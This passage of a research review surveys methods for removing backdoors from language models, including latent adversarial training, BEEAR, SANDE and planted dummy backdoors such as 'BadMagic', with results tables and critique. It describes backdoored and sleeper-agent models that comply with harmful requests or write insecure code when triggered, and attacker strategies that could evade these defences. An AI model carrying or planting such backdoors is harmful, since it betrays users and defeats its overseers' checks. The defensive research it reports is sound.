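| 2 | `23\/**9821;` | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 3 | `SpyL4bb` | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 4 | `ILoveAppleJuice` | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
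| 5 | `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Model 1 improved even more. Its triggered reward was −12.7 after plain DPO and 2.4 after DPO with both LAT and strings.

After LAT, these four models scored between 3.9 and 4.3 on prompts without a trigger, so the trigger still had some effect. By the same rough estimate as before, the success rate of Model 2's trigger was 76% after plain DPO, about 10% after LAT, and 2% after LAT with strings. The figures for Models 3 and 5 are similar. For Model 4, the rates after LAT and LAT with strings were 46% and 39%, which would still be very useful to an attacker.

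Adding the strings to LAT raised the triggered reward by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Adding them to plain DPO raised it by 4.5 points in Model 2, so they matter less when the latent attack is present. It is also unclear whether they help because they resemble the trigger. Cod's string for Model 5 hardly worked as a trigger and added nothing to plain DPO, but using it with LAT came with a gain of about half a point. The gain in Model 3 is small enough to be due to chance.

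LAT did little harm to the models' other abilities. MMLU scores fell from 46.4% to about 45.8%. Sheshadri and colleagues put the loss at less than one percentage point compared with DPO, except that Model 5 fell to 44.1% when they combined LAT with strings.

LAT was hard to set up in these experiments because the choice of data, layers and $\varepsilon$ all affected the results. The value of $\varepsilon$ was chosen by trying a range of values. If the triggered reward guided that choice, a real defender, who doesn't know the trigger, could not repeat it.

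They also say that LAT "is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem", which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. None of the five contest models was a sleeper agent of the kind Hubinger and colleagues built, and plain DPO had already weakened three of the backdoors.

### BEEAR: one shift for every prompt

A month earlier, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, had tested a similar method on a wider range of backdoors, including a sleeper agent. They first ran several backdoored models on the same prompts with and without the trigger, and plotted the ninth-layer activations along the directions in which they varied most. In each model, the trigger shifted the prompts' activations in roughly the same direction. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, similarly reported that a single direction in a model's activations can largely capture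 a backdoor.

If a trigger does much the same thing to every prompt, the defender can look for one shift that works on all of them. BEEAR therefore optimises a single $\delta$, where LAT finds a new one for each example. Let $\ell(y \mid x, \delta)$ be the usual loss on response $y$, which is low when the model finds $y$ likely. The inner problem is

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell(y_h \mid x_i, \delta) - \ell(y_s \mid x_i, \delta)\Big]$$

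so the shift should make the unwanted response likely and the safe one unlikely across all $N$ harmful requests. The outer problem trains the model to respond safely despite the shift, and to keep doing well on $M$ ordinary examples with no shift:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(y_s \mid x_i, \delta^*) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(y_j \mid x_j)$$

The method alternates between learning the shift and training the model against it. Zeng and colleagues applied the shift at the ninth layer, to the last five tokens of the prompt. For most models, the unwanted response $y_h$ was just the word "Sure", and the safe responses were the model's own refusals when no trigger was present. A defender cannot measure the real trigger's success rate, so Zeng and colleagues stopped training when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, had stabilized.

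They tried this on eight backdoored models.

| Backdoor | Models | Attack success rate before | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples, short trigger | 4 | 85% to 91% | 5% to 9% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples, 60-token trigger | 1 | 82.5% | 0% |
| Poisoned feedback, contest Model 1 | 1 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Poisoned feedback, contest Model 5 | 1 | 95.0% | 2.5% |
| Sleeper agent that writes insecure code | 1 | 47% | 0% |

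The paper's summary reports a drop from above 95% to below 1% for poisoned feedback, which matches the result for contest Model 1. On the two contest models, the safety reward with the trigger rose to about 2.7, almost the same as without it. LAT with strings reached 2.4 and 3.0 on the same models, though the two groups may have used different test prompts.

The sleeper agent result is less certain than it looks because it rests on only 17 coding tasks. Zeng and colleagues rebuilt the agent in Mistral-7B, a smaller open model, which wrote insecure code in 8 of the tasks before the defence and in none afterwards. A model that still wrote insecure code 16% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of writing none in 17 tasks. The defender also knew much more about this backdoor than about the others, because its examples of unwanted behaviour were 1,000 pieces of insecure code set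 aside from the attacker's own dataset before the attack.

MT-Bench scores rose in all eight models, but the attacks had damaged some of them, which left room for improvement. One scored 3.6 before the defence, whereas the model it came from can reach 6.4.

The most direct evidence for learning stand-ins inside the model comes from a comparison with text stand-ins. Zeng and colleagues ran the same two-level training with strings found by GCG in place of the shift, always putting the string at the end of the prompt. One model had a 12-token trigger at the end of its prompts, and another had the same trigger at the start.

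| Stand-in | Success rate left, trigger at the end | Success rate left, trigger at the start | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-token string | 41.7% | 87.5% | 10 to 11 hours |
| 12-token string | 6.6% | 79.2% | 21 to 23 hours |
| BEEAR | 5.0% | 8.3% | 0.1 hours |

The string worked well only when its length and position matched the trigger's, which a defender would not know. BEEAR also changes only the end of the prompt, but by the ninth layer the vectors of the last few tokens contain information from the rest of the prompt, which may be why the trigger's position mattered so little.

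### The 2026 retest

Iwahana and colleagues compared BEEAR with their own method, which plants a known backdoor and removes it. They tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three backdoors that switch off refusals. To measure utility, they had GPT-4o rate the model's answers to the MT-Bench questions from 0 to 10. The table also shows the results of simply fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful requests.

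| Trigger | Success rate before | After refusal training | After BEEAR | Utility before | Utility after BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 5.30 | 1.59 |
| Shakespeare style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 5.21 | 4.74 |
| Grammatical pattern | 77.8% | 24.2% | 16.2% | 5.04 | 4.56 |

BEEAR lowered the success rate further than refusal training in every case. But it left the style trigger working on more than half of the requests, and it nearly ruined the model whose trigger was a random string. That model's 8.1% success rate is weak evidence of a repair, because a model that refused everything would score 0% and also have very low utility.

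Poor tuning could explain part of the gap. Iwahana and colleagues followed BEEAR's official code, report a single run and say they generally did not tune settings. They attacked the tenth layer, within the range of 9 to 12 that Zeng and colleagues recommend, but the best layer differed between models in the original tests. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) reports a much better result with a similar model, Llama-3.1-8B, in which BEEAR cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor to 0.5%.

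Tuning could probably fix the loss of utility. In the original experiments, helpfulness collapsed when the outer problem included no ordinary examples, and about 50 of them were enough to prevent this. A defender can also measure helpfulness without knowing the trigger, and on seeing the MT-Bench score fall towards 1.59 would stop and try a lower learning rate or more ordinary data.

Tuning is a less satisfying answer for the style trigger. That model kept most of its utility and refused 99% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so the defender would have seen nothing wrong. Perhaps another layer or a longer run would have removed the backdoor, but without the real trigger, a defender can't measure its success rate and so can't choose between settings that all look equally good.

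The type of trigger may also help explain the failure. All eight of the original backdoors used fixed strings, as did the models in which Zeng and colleagues saw the uniform shift, whereas a style changes the whole prompt. Iwahana and colleagues found that different types of trigger change the activations in similar ways in the later layers, but that the similarity varies more in the early ones. At the tenth layer of 32, a shift that leads to "Sure" might therefore not closely resemble the effect of Shakespearean English. This can't be the full explanation, because BEEAR reduced one backdoor to 16.2% even though its trigger was a grammatical pattern, not a fixed string.

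The search could also miss the backdoor and find a general way to suppress refusals, just as searches for text often find jailbreaks. The two effects are hard to separate. Kim and colleagues found that the direction of a backdoor overlaps substantially with directions that control refusal, even when the backdoor was meant to change the sentiment of the model's answers. In their experiments, deleting the backdoor's direction without protecting refusal made the model more harmful. The overlap may partly help a method like BEEAR, since training a model to withstand the suppression of its refusals could weaken a trigger that works in a similar way.

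Kim and colleagues also note that the success of BEEAR and similar defences varies across models and attacks, and the evidence so far supports this. BEEAR can work very well against fixed-string triggers, but nobody has shown that it does so reliably against other kinds.

### SANDE: a soft prompt that imitates the trigger

LAT and BEEAR change activations partway through the model. SANDE, introduced in *Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), instead puts its stand-in at the input, as a soft prompt whose vectors do not have to match any real token.

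Li and colleagues first considered a defender who knows the trigger. When a prompt contains "Current year 2023", their main test backdoor makes the model start its answer with "You are stupid" and then answer normally. To remove the backdoor, they put the trigger in ordinary prompts and trained the model to give only the good answer, which they call overwriting. They could have trained the model to make the backdoored responses less likely, but each one also contains a good answer, so this would teach the model to avoid good answers too.

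If the defender does not know the trigger, SANDE works in two stages. Let $r$ be the unwanted text, here "You are stupid", and let $p$ be the soft prompt. In the first stage, the model stays frozen and the defender optimises $p$ until it brings out the unwanted text:

$$p^* = \arg\min_{p} \; -\sum_{x} \log p_\theta(r \mid p, x)$$

In the second stage, the soft prompt stays frozen and the defender trains the model to give the good answer $y$ in its presence:

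$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid p^*, x)$$

Li and colleagues call $p$ a "parrot prompt" because it imitates the trigger. Unlike LAT and BEEAR, SANDE learns its stand-in once and does not update it as the model changes.

They also tried a version in which the defender knows only the first token of the unwanted text. The table gives results for four backdoored models, two based on Llama-2-7B and two on Qwen1.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba. Each backdoor worked at least 99.9% of the time before the defence.

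| What the defender knows | Attack success rate afterwards | Change in MMLU score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 0% to 0.02% | −0.9 to +0.6 |
| The full unwanted text | 0% to 0.34% | −2.8 to −0.2 |
| The first token of the unwanted text | 0% to 0.13% | −4.5 to −2.1 |

All three versions removed the backdoor, but the repair had greater downsides when the defender knew less. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the soft prompts are imperfect copies of the trigger.

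Ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean data left the success rate between 95% and 100%, so the soft prompt clearly made the difference in this test. When the clean data came from a different collection, ordinary fine-tuning alone cut the success rates of the two Llama backdoors to 5.7% and 1.2%, while the two Qwen backdoors still worked about 99% of the time. SANDE reduced all four rates to 0.05% or less. The Qwen results are better evidence that the soft prompt helps, because fine-tuning alone does not explain them.

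SANDE also worked on four other pairs of triggers and insults in a Qwen model, leaving the backdoors with success rates of at most 1.3%. It also worked against a backdoor that produced one of several insults at random.

SANDE puts its soft prompt at the start of the prompt, so Zeng and colleagues object that it relies on knowing where the trigger goes. But the backdoor still disappeared when Li and colleagues moved the soft prompt to later positions. A more serious limitation is that all of these backdoors add a short, fixed insult to the start of an otherwise normal answer, so the defender's target is exactly the text the attacker chose. When a backdoor switches off refusals, the harmful responses are all different, and the defender has to guess a common opening, as BEEAR does with "Sure".

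### Describing the unwanted behaviour

All three methods need some description of what the attacker wants. For LAT, a general collection of harmful text was enough. BEEAR used harmful requests and the word "Sure" for most models, but needed samples of insecure code for the sleeper agent. SANDE needs at least the first token of the response.

The description of the bad behaviour determines what the inner search looks for. If it is wrong, the search finds a change that causes some other bad behaviour, and the outer training repairs that instead. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of an attacker who wants the model to produce particular web addresses while the defender is guarding against jailbreaks.

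Li and colleagues argue that an unwanted response is easier to spot than a trigger, because a backdoor has to do something noticeable to be useful to the attacker. This is convincing for insults but less so for insecure code, which can look like any other code and has no telltale first word. The defender also has to come across the response, and a backdoor with a rare trigger may not produce it until after the model is in use.

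Untargeted LAT avoids the assumption because its search needs only examples of good behaviour to push the model away from. Casper and colleagues used it to remove backdoors without any inputs that triggered them. But having a target does seem to help. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two versions as defences against jailbreaks, the untargeted version did about as well or slightly worse on most attacks and much worse on two. They did not repeat the comparison on the backdoored models.

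## Planting a known backdoor and removing it

A defender who searches for a stand-in trigger can find an ordinary jailbreak instead, and may have no way to tell the difference. Planting a backdoor avoids this search, because the defender chooses the trigger and can check that it works before training the backdoor away.

A planted trigger can also bring out the bad behaviour much more often than a found one. The red-team prompts in the sleeper agent experiment did so about 10% of the time. In the main experiments of Iwahana and colleagues, the planted trigger worked on 72% to 84% of harmful requests, so the training that followed had plenty of bad behaviour to correct.

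### Locphylax

In *Backdoor Collapse* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Lin, Yu and colleagues describe Locphylax, a method that plants two backdoors and then removes both. They assume that the defender has the model's parameters and some clean training data, but doesn't know the trigger, the attacker's behaviour or how the attacker installed the backdoor.

In the first stage, the defender fine-tunes the model on clean examples mixed with prompts that contain "Make life better" or "Ahihihihihi". The answer to every prompt with one of these triggers is "What can I say", a neutral phrase that has nothing to do with the attacker's aim. A second term in the loss pulls the two planted triggers together inside the model. Let $h_i$ be the final-layer activation for prompt $i$, $I_k$ the set of prompts with planted trigger $k$, and $\mu_k$ their average activation. The extra term is

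$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i\in I_k}\Big(\lVert h_i-\mu_1\rVert^2+\lVert h_i-\mu_2\rVert^2\Big)$$

$L_{\text{cluster}}$ is small when all the activations lie close to both averages. The total loss is $L_{\text{inj}} + \alpha L_{\text{cluster}}$, where $L_{\text{inj}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and $\alpha$ is a power of ten chosen so that the two terms start at the same order of magnitude. Neither term includes the attacker's trigger, because the defender doesn't know it.

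In the second stage, the defender trains the model to give normal answers to clean prompts and to prompts with the planted triggers. Lin and colleagues demonstrate this on a Llama model with a backdoor that makes it start its answers with "Aha" when the prompt contains "Current year 2024". When asked to judge the sentiment of a hostile film review with this trigger, the model answers "Aha, negative" before the first stage, "What can I say" after the first stage, and "Negative" after the second.

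They ran the main test on three models with this "Aha" backdoor. The trigger was the word "cf", the phrase about 2024, or a passage of Shakespeare. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the three triggers.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% | 96.6% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% | 73.8% |
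| Distillation | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% | 68.2% |
| PDB | 39.9% | 18.1% | 39.0% | 32.3% |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% | 18.5% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Distillation trains the backdoored model to imitate a copy that the defender has fine-tuned on clean data. PDB plants a defensive backdoor but does not remove it. Fine-Mixing blends the model's parameters with those of the clean pretrained model, so the defender needs that model. Lin and colleagues report that Locphylax outperforms existing methods by 28.1% to 69.3%, but in this test it beat Fine-Mixing by only about 14 percentage points. Fine-Mixing was less consistent, leaving one trigger working 52.5% of the time, while the worst result for Locphylax was 9.2%.

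The repair barely harmed ordinary performance. Accuracy on clean reviews rose slightly in all three models, and the average MMLU score was 63.65%, a little higher than before.

An extra "Aha" is mild misbehaviour, so the tests on other backdoors matter more. Lin and colleagues also tested Locphylax on Models 1 and 2 from the trigger-finding contest, and on models that an attacker had backdoored by directly editing a few parameters. After Locphylax, the backdoors' success rates were at most 8.25%. Plain DPO had not weakened the trigger of contest Model 1 at all.

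A backdoor whose trigger was a grammatical pattern was harder to remove, and still worked 23% of the time. Lin and colleagues also built a backdoor that makes the model begin with a refusal and then comply. Locphylax reduced this backdoor's success rate to zero in two models, but the test had only 26 samples. A trigger that still worked one time in ten would have about a 6% chance of failing all 26 times.

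### Do the backdoors gather in one place?

Lin and colleagues say that Locphylax works because existing and newly planted backdoors cluster in the same region of the model's activation space. They planted their two triggers in a backdoored Qwen model and recorded the final-layer activations at the last token of each prompt. They plotted these with t-SNE, a technique that tries to place similar points close together. Prompts with the attacker's trigger landed beside prompts with the planted triggers, away from the clean prompts. The pattern was less orderly at layer 17 of 28.

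They attribute the result to the planted response overwriting the attacker's. After the first stage, the attacker's trigger also tends to produce "What can I say", even though no training example paired the two. The second stage then corrects that response for every trigger at once. They say the overwriting is incomplete without the clustering term.

Overwriting alone could produce the pattern on the map. The model chooses the first token of its answer from the final-layer activations at the last token of the prompt, so prompts that lead to the same answer will tend to have similar activations there, even if the model processed them differently in earlier layers. The map adds little to the observation that the answers are the same.

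Better evidence comes from an experiment on attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens the model draws on. Lin and colleagues made single heads attend evenly to all earlier tokens and measured how far the attack success rate fell. Before planting, the attacker's trigger depended most on heads in layer 18. Afterwards it depended most on layer 4, as the planted triggers did, and disabling one head there reduced its success by about 95%. In contest Model 1, the dependence moved from layers 5 and 11 to layers 4, 6 and 7. Planting changed how the attacker's trigger worked inside both models, which a change in the answer's wording would not explain.

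A defender can't count on overwriting in every model, since it was uncommon when Huang and colleagues planted second backdoors.

### A worked example with "BadMagic"

Iwahana and colleagues published a simpler method in June 2026. They plant one backdoor, which they call a dummy backdoor, and give it the behaviour they think the attacker wanted. They assume the defender knows the attacker's aim, such as getting answers to harmful requests, but not the trigger. They expected that removing the dummy backdoor would also remove the attacker's, because different triggers for the same behaviour change the model's activations in similar ways.

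Suppose that a defender downloads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the random-string backdoor described earlier. The repair has two rounds of supervised fine-tuning:

1. To plant the dummy backdoor, the defender inserts "BadMagic" into 200 harmful requests and pairs each with a response that complies. They add 200 harmful requests without a trigger, paired with refusals, because fine-tuning can otherwise weaken the model's refusals in general.
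2. To remove it, the defender pairs 200 harmful requests containing "BadMagic" with refusals and trains on those alone.

The second round minimises the proxy objective $L_{\text{proxy}}$ with "BadMagic" as the only stand-in. Each round makes five passes over its data and trains LoRA adapters, small sets of added parameters, instead of the whole model. The two rounds together took just under eight minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows the model's results at each stage of the repair. Utility is again the average MT-Bench rating out of 10.

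| | Downloaded model | After planting | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the random string | 83.8% | 80.8% | 1.0% |
| Success rate of "BadMagic" | 33.3% | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmful requests without a trigger | 5.1% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| Utility | 5.30 | 5.26 | 5.44 |

"BadMagic" already worked on a third of the requests before the defender planted anything. The model had apparently learned to comply with any prompt that contained an odd string, which probably made this an easy case. But in the models whose trigger was a Shakespearean style or a grammatical pattern, "BadMagic" initially worked on only 9% and 5% of requests, and removing the planted backdoor still disabled most of the attacker's.

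Iwahana and colleagues repeated the experiment with models from three families. Each cell gives the attack success rate of the unknown trigger before and after the repair.

| Unknown trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% → 1.0% | 84.9% → 1.0% | 77.8% → 0.0% |
| Shakespeare style | 92.9% → 7.1% | 87.9% → 3.0% | 86.9% → 1.0% |
| Grammatical pattern | 77.8% → 2.0% | 74.8% → 1.0% | 54.6% → 0.0% |

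Utility stayed about level or rose in the Llama and Qwen models but fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 in the Mistral models.

The method also suits a developer who plans to fine-tune a model on outside data and suspects that some of it is poisoned. The developer mixes the "BadMagic" examples into the training data, so the model learns both backdoors together, and then runs the removal round. In this setting, success rates across the three families fell from 52–90% to at most 3%, and the Mistral models did not lose utility.

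### What the planted backdoor adds

Part of this improvement might come from the extra practice at refusing. The refusal training that Iwahana and colleagues compared with BEEAR tests this, because its prompts contained no trigger. On the same Llama models, they also tried three methods that don't target refusals. Pruning sets the smallest parameters to zero, quantization stores the parameters with less precision, and CROW trains neighbouring layers to have similar activations.

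| Defence | Random string | Shakespeare style | Grammatical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Quantization | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| Pruning | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Refusal training | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Planting and removing "BadMagic" | 1% | 7% | 2% |

The style trigger gives the clearest evidence that planting helps, because refusal training barely affected it. For the grammatical pattern, refusal training had already removed most of the backdoor's effect.

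Refusal training and the dummy backdoor method used the same learning rate, which makes the comparison fairer. Li and Kim (2026) found in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* that part of CROW's earlier success came from an unusually high learning rate. Ordinary fine-tuning at that rate also weakened backdoors significantly.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the planting step, since the dummy backdoor method also includes an extra round of training. Iwahana and colleagues did not include a closer control, which would train the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" without planting the backdoor first. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from practising refusals when an odd word is present. This control would be most informative for the style trigger, where "BadMagic" had little effect before planting, so refusal training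 alone would have had little to correct.

### Several backdoors and larger models

An attacker might install more than one backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues trained models with all three unknown triggers at once and added the known trigger, "BadMagic", to the same training data. Before removal, the unknown triggers worked on 57% to 96% of requests, depending on the model and trigger. Removing the planted backdoor reduced every rate to 4% or less. In the Llama model, it also reduced the success rate of a trigger split into two parts, "2024" and the random string, from 66% to zero.

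Model size made little difference within the Qwen2.5 family. In models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the success rates of the three unknown triggers, tested one at a time, fell from 72–91% to at most 3%. These tests covered only the setting in which the developer controls training, so they don't show whether the method repairs a large model that already has a backdoor when the developer receives it.

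Most of the experiments trained LoRA adapters. When Iwahana and colleagues instead trained all the parameters of a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the unknown triggers still worked on 2% to 6% of requests after removal. The utility scores, which started at only about 2, also fell.

The method also worked for another behaviour, as long as the planted backdoor matched it. In Mistral models that begin their answers with "You are stupid" when triggered, planting and then removing a backdoor with the same insult cut success rates from at least 96% to at most 3%. Utility fell from about 4.6 to just under 4.0, mostly during the planting round.

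A writing style or a grammatical pattern can replace "BadMagic" as the planted trigger with similar results. But in the Llama models, harmful requests in a Bible-like style already got past the refusals 82% to 86% of the time before the defender planted a backdoor with that style as its trigger. Paraphrasing a harmful request in this style may itself disguise it. If Shakespearean English does the same, that trigger's 93% success rate is partly due to ordinary jailbreaking, and the repair may have improved the model's general resistance to jailbreaks as well as removing a backdoor.

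### Weak points in the measurements

Each success rate for harmful requests comes from 99 test prompts and a single training run. The difference between 93% and 7% is far too large to be chance, but the exact success rate that remains after removal is uncertain. If a trigger worked on 4% of requests, a test of 99 prompts would still show at most one success about one time in eleven. Without repeated runs, it is also unclear how often the same procedure would leave a stronger backdoor.

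Detecting refusals by stock phrases can also err in both directions. It counts nonsense as a successful attack, and it counts a response that apologises and then gives the harmful instructions as a refusal. The second error is more worrying after training on refusals, because a model could learn the phrases without learning to withhold the answer. Lin and colleagues built a backdoor that makes a model refuse first and then comply, and this test would count those responses as refusals.

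Iwahana and colleagues also did not report whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests that contain a trigger. All 200 removal examples pair "BadMagic" with a refusal, so a model could meet the training objective by refusing whenever "BadMagic" appears. If the attacker's trigger has a similar effect inside the model, it might cause refusals too. This would hardly matter if the trigger were a random string, but if it were Shakespearean English, the model would refuse even harmless requests written in that style. The utility scores don't measure this, because the MT-Bench questions contain no triggers.

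In a separate experiment on school mathematics, the backdoor made the model answer incorrectly, and the removal examples paired "BadMagic" with correct solutions. Removal raised the Llama model's accuracy on questions with the unknown trigger from 2% to 70.5%, almost equal to its 72% on questions without a trigger. So removal can restore normal answers to harmless questions when the removal examples contain such answers. A defender repairing refusals could add harmless requests with "BadMagic" and helpful answers, and measure the result directly.

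Iwahana and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who knows about it. They suggest that such an attacker might design a backdoor that changes the model's activations differently from the dummy backdoor.

### P2P: keeping the planted backdoor

A developer can also plant a backdoor and leave it in. *P2P* (Poison-to-Poison; Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the defender is fine-tuning a model on data that may contain poisoned examples. The defender controls the training and the finished system, but doesn't know which examples are poisoned, what the trigger is or what it does.

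The defender adds a harmless trigger to 20% to 30% of the examples and gives those examples new labels. In a task with $n$ possible labels, label $i$ becomes $i+n$. If 0 means a negative review and 1 a positive one, the new labels are 2 and 3. If the task is to write text, the defender adds a fixed prefix to the answer instead.

Once the model is in use, the system adds the harmless trigger to every input and reads the answer from the new labels. Poisoned examples taught the model to link the attacker's trigger to an old label, such as 0. The harmless trigger directs the model to the new labels instead, so that link has less influence.

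Zhao and colleagues tested this on models with about 8 billion parameters. Before the defence, the attacks succeeded at least 85% of the time. Afterwards, they succeeded at most 2% of the time on news classification and 0.8% on mathematics problems, but up to 19.7% on one set of customer reviews. Accuracy on clean inputs changed little.

P2P overrides the attacker's backdoor without training it away. The original poisoned examples stay in the training data with their old labels, so the attacker's trigger may work as before on any input that lacks the harmless trigger. The method therefore suits a company that runs its own model behind an interface and can add the harmless trigger to every request. It would protect a downloadable model only if every user added the harmless trigger to every input.

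### Planting several backdoors to find shared parameters

Li and Kim use planted backdoors to locate the parameters that a backdoor depends on. They backdoored Llama-2-7B and then undid parts of the backdoor training. Undoing the changes to the MLP layers, which process each token's activations separately, disabled the backdoor, but only when they did this in at least 12 consecutive MLP layers. The backdoor still worked after they undid the changes to the attention layers.

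To decide what to cut, they make six pairs of models from the suspicious one. For pair $i$, they train one copy on 500 clean examples plus versions of those examples with a new trigger and an unwanted response. They train the other copy on the clean examples only. The difference between the two copies' parameters is

$$\Delta_i = \theta_i^{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_i^{\text{clean}}$$

Both copies start with whatever backdoor the attacker left, so its contribution largely cancels. The defender therefore doesn't need a clean version of the original model. Li and Kim then score each channel $j$, a single unit of an MLP layer with its weights:

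$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<l}\max\big\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{l,j})\big\}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, six in the main experiments. The first term is large if planting a backdoor changes the channel a lot, and the second is large if different backdoors change it in the same direction. The method resets the highest-scoring channels to random values: 3% of channels in a 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in a 13-billion-parameter model. It then restores the model's fluency by fine-tuning on about 200 clean examples.

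Some of the backdoors tested make the model insult the user, and others make it refuse harmless requests. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over five kinds of trigger, for a defender who can change all the model's parameters.

| Behaviour and model | No defence | Best other method | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, Llama-2-7B | 28.2% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| Insults, Llama-2-13B | 52.4% | 17.9% | 3.2% |
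| Refusals, Llama-2-7B | 82.0% | 43.6% | 6.7% |
| Refusals, Llama-2-13B | 84.8% | 61.8% | 26.5% |

Some of the insult backdoors hardly worked even before removal, so the first two rows are less impressive than the third. When the attacker had put the backdoor in a LoRA adapter and the defender could change only the adapter, the refusal backdoors fell to 10.8% and 12.9%.

Using several planted backdoors helped. In one test with a refusal backdoor, the backdoor still worked 40.9% of the time after removal with one pair of models, and 10.7% with six. But the channels may not need to be shared in the sense the second term measures, which is agreement in direction. Scoring by the size of the change alone left a success rate of 10.3%, while scoring by agreement alone left 77.0%. Agreement mainly helped preserve ordinary performance, which was slightly better with the combined score.

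*Plato's Form* (2026) describes a related method that builds a "prototype" of a backdoor from pairs of clean and backdoored models, then weakens the parts of a suspicious model that match it. Clean models match the prototype only weakly, so the method does them little harm, which is useful to a defender who isn't sure that the model has a backdoor.

Li and Kim's defender, like that of Iwahana and colleagues, has to guess roughly what the attacker wanted, although Li and Kim say that it needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. When they chose the channels by planting insult backdoors, a refusal backdoor still worked 84% of the time, compared with 7.5% when the planted backdoors matched it. They conclude that the planted backdoors have to come from the same kind of task as the attacker's.

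## When removal carries over to unseen triggers

A defender who plants a backdoor and trains it away relies on the removal transferring to the attacker's trigger. Two papers from June 2026 seem to disagree about when this happens. Bouger and colleagues found transfer between quite different behaviours. In one of their models, training against a trigger for lowercase text also disabled a trigger for French. Iwahana and colleagues found much less transfer when the planted backdoor and the attacker's had different aims.

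### Removing one backdoor out of eight

Bouger and colleagues studied models with eight backdoors each, in four classes. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words.

| Class | What the model does after the trigger |
|---|---|
| Language | Continues in French, or in German |
| Sentiment | Describes a positive situation, or a negative one |
| Fixed sentence | Writes "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
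| Case | Writes only capitals, or only lowercase letters |

Bouger and colleagues used six models, a small one and an 8-billion-parameter one from each of three families: Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon. Gaperon's developers had planted French and German triggers during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues installed the other backdoors themselves with 50 more steps of pretraining on educational web pages. For each backdoor, they altered 1% of the texts so that a normal opening of 25 to 50 words was followed by the trigger and then the backdoor behaviour.

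To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on new web pages. In 1% of these, they inserted the trigger but kept the original continuation, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. Each step used 1,024 texts, so each removal used only about 205 texts with the trigger. A control run used the same kind of text without triggers. Afterwards, they tested every trigger on 1,000 new texts.

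In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the control run left all eight backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the results. Removing the German, uppercase or lowercase backdoor also disabled the French one. The effects were mostly mutual, as removing language backdoors also weakened the case backdoors. General ability hardly changed, with MMLU scores between 62.1% and 62.7% after the removals, compared with 62.8% after the control run.

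The fixed sentences were the exception in every model family. In the Llama model, both sentences still triggered their backdoors almost every time after removing any backdoor from another class. But removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism, so removing its backdoor disturbs parts that other backdoors need, while removing the others does too little to disturb it.

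Removal also carried over between backdoors learned at different stages of training. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other and also affected the lowercase backdoor, which the model had learned much later.

In tests on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, transfer grew when more of the removal texts contained the trigger and when the learning rate was higher. Li and Kim found when they examined CROW that a higher learning rate can weaken backdoors by itself, so part of the increase at higher learning rates may not be transfer.

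Bouger and colleagues propose that defenders plant backdoors on purpose and remove them later, either during pretraining or in a finished model. They did not test this. Each of their removals targeted one of the eight backdoors already in the model, not one added for the purpose.

### Comparing what two removals change

Bouger and colleagues suspected that removing one backdoor disables another when the two removals change the model in similar ways. They defined the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) to measure how similar the changes are.

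The measure treats the model as a collection of components, namely its attention heads and MLP layers. Let $h_0^{(\ell)}(x)$ be the activation of component $\ell$ at the last token of text $x$ in the backdoored model, and $h_i^{(\ell)}(x)$ the same activation after training run $i$. The average shift in that component over a set of texts $D$ is

$$\bar d_i^{(\ell)}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \delta\big(h_0^{(\ell)}(x),\, h_i^{(\ell)}(x)\big)$$

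where $\delta$ is the cosine distance, which is zero if the two vectors point the same way. CASD adds up the differences between the shifts from two training runs:

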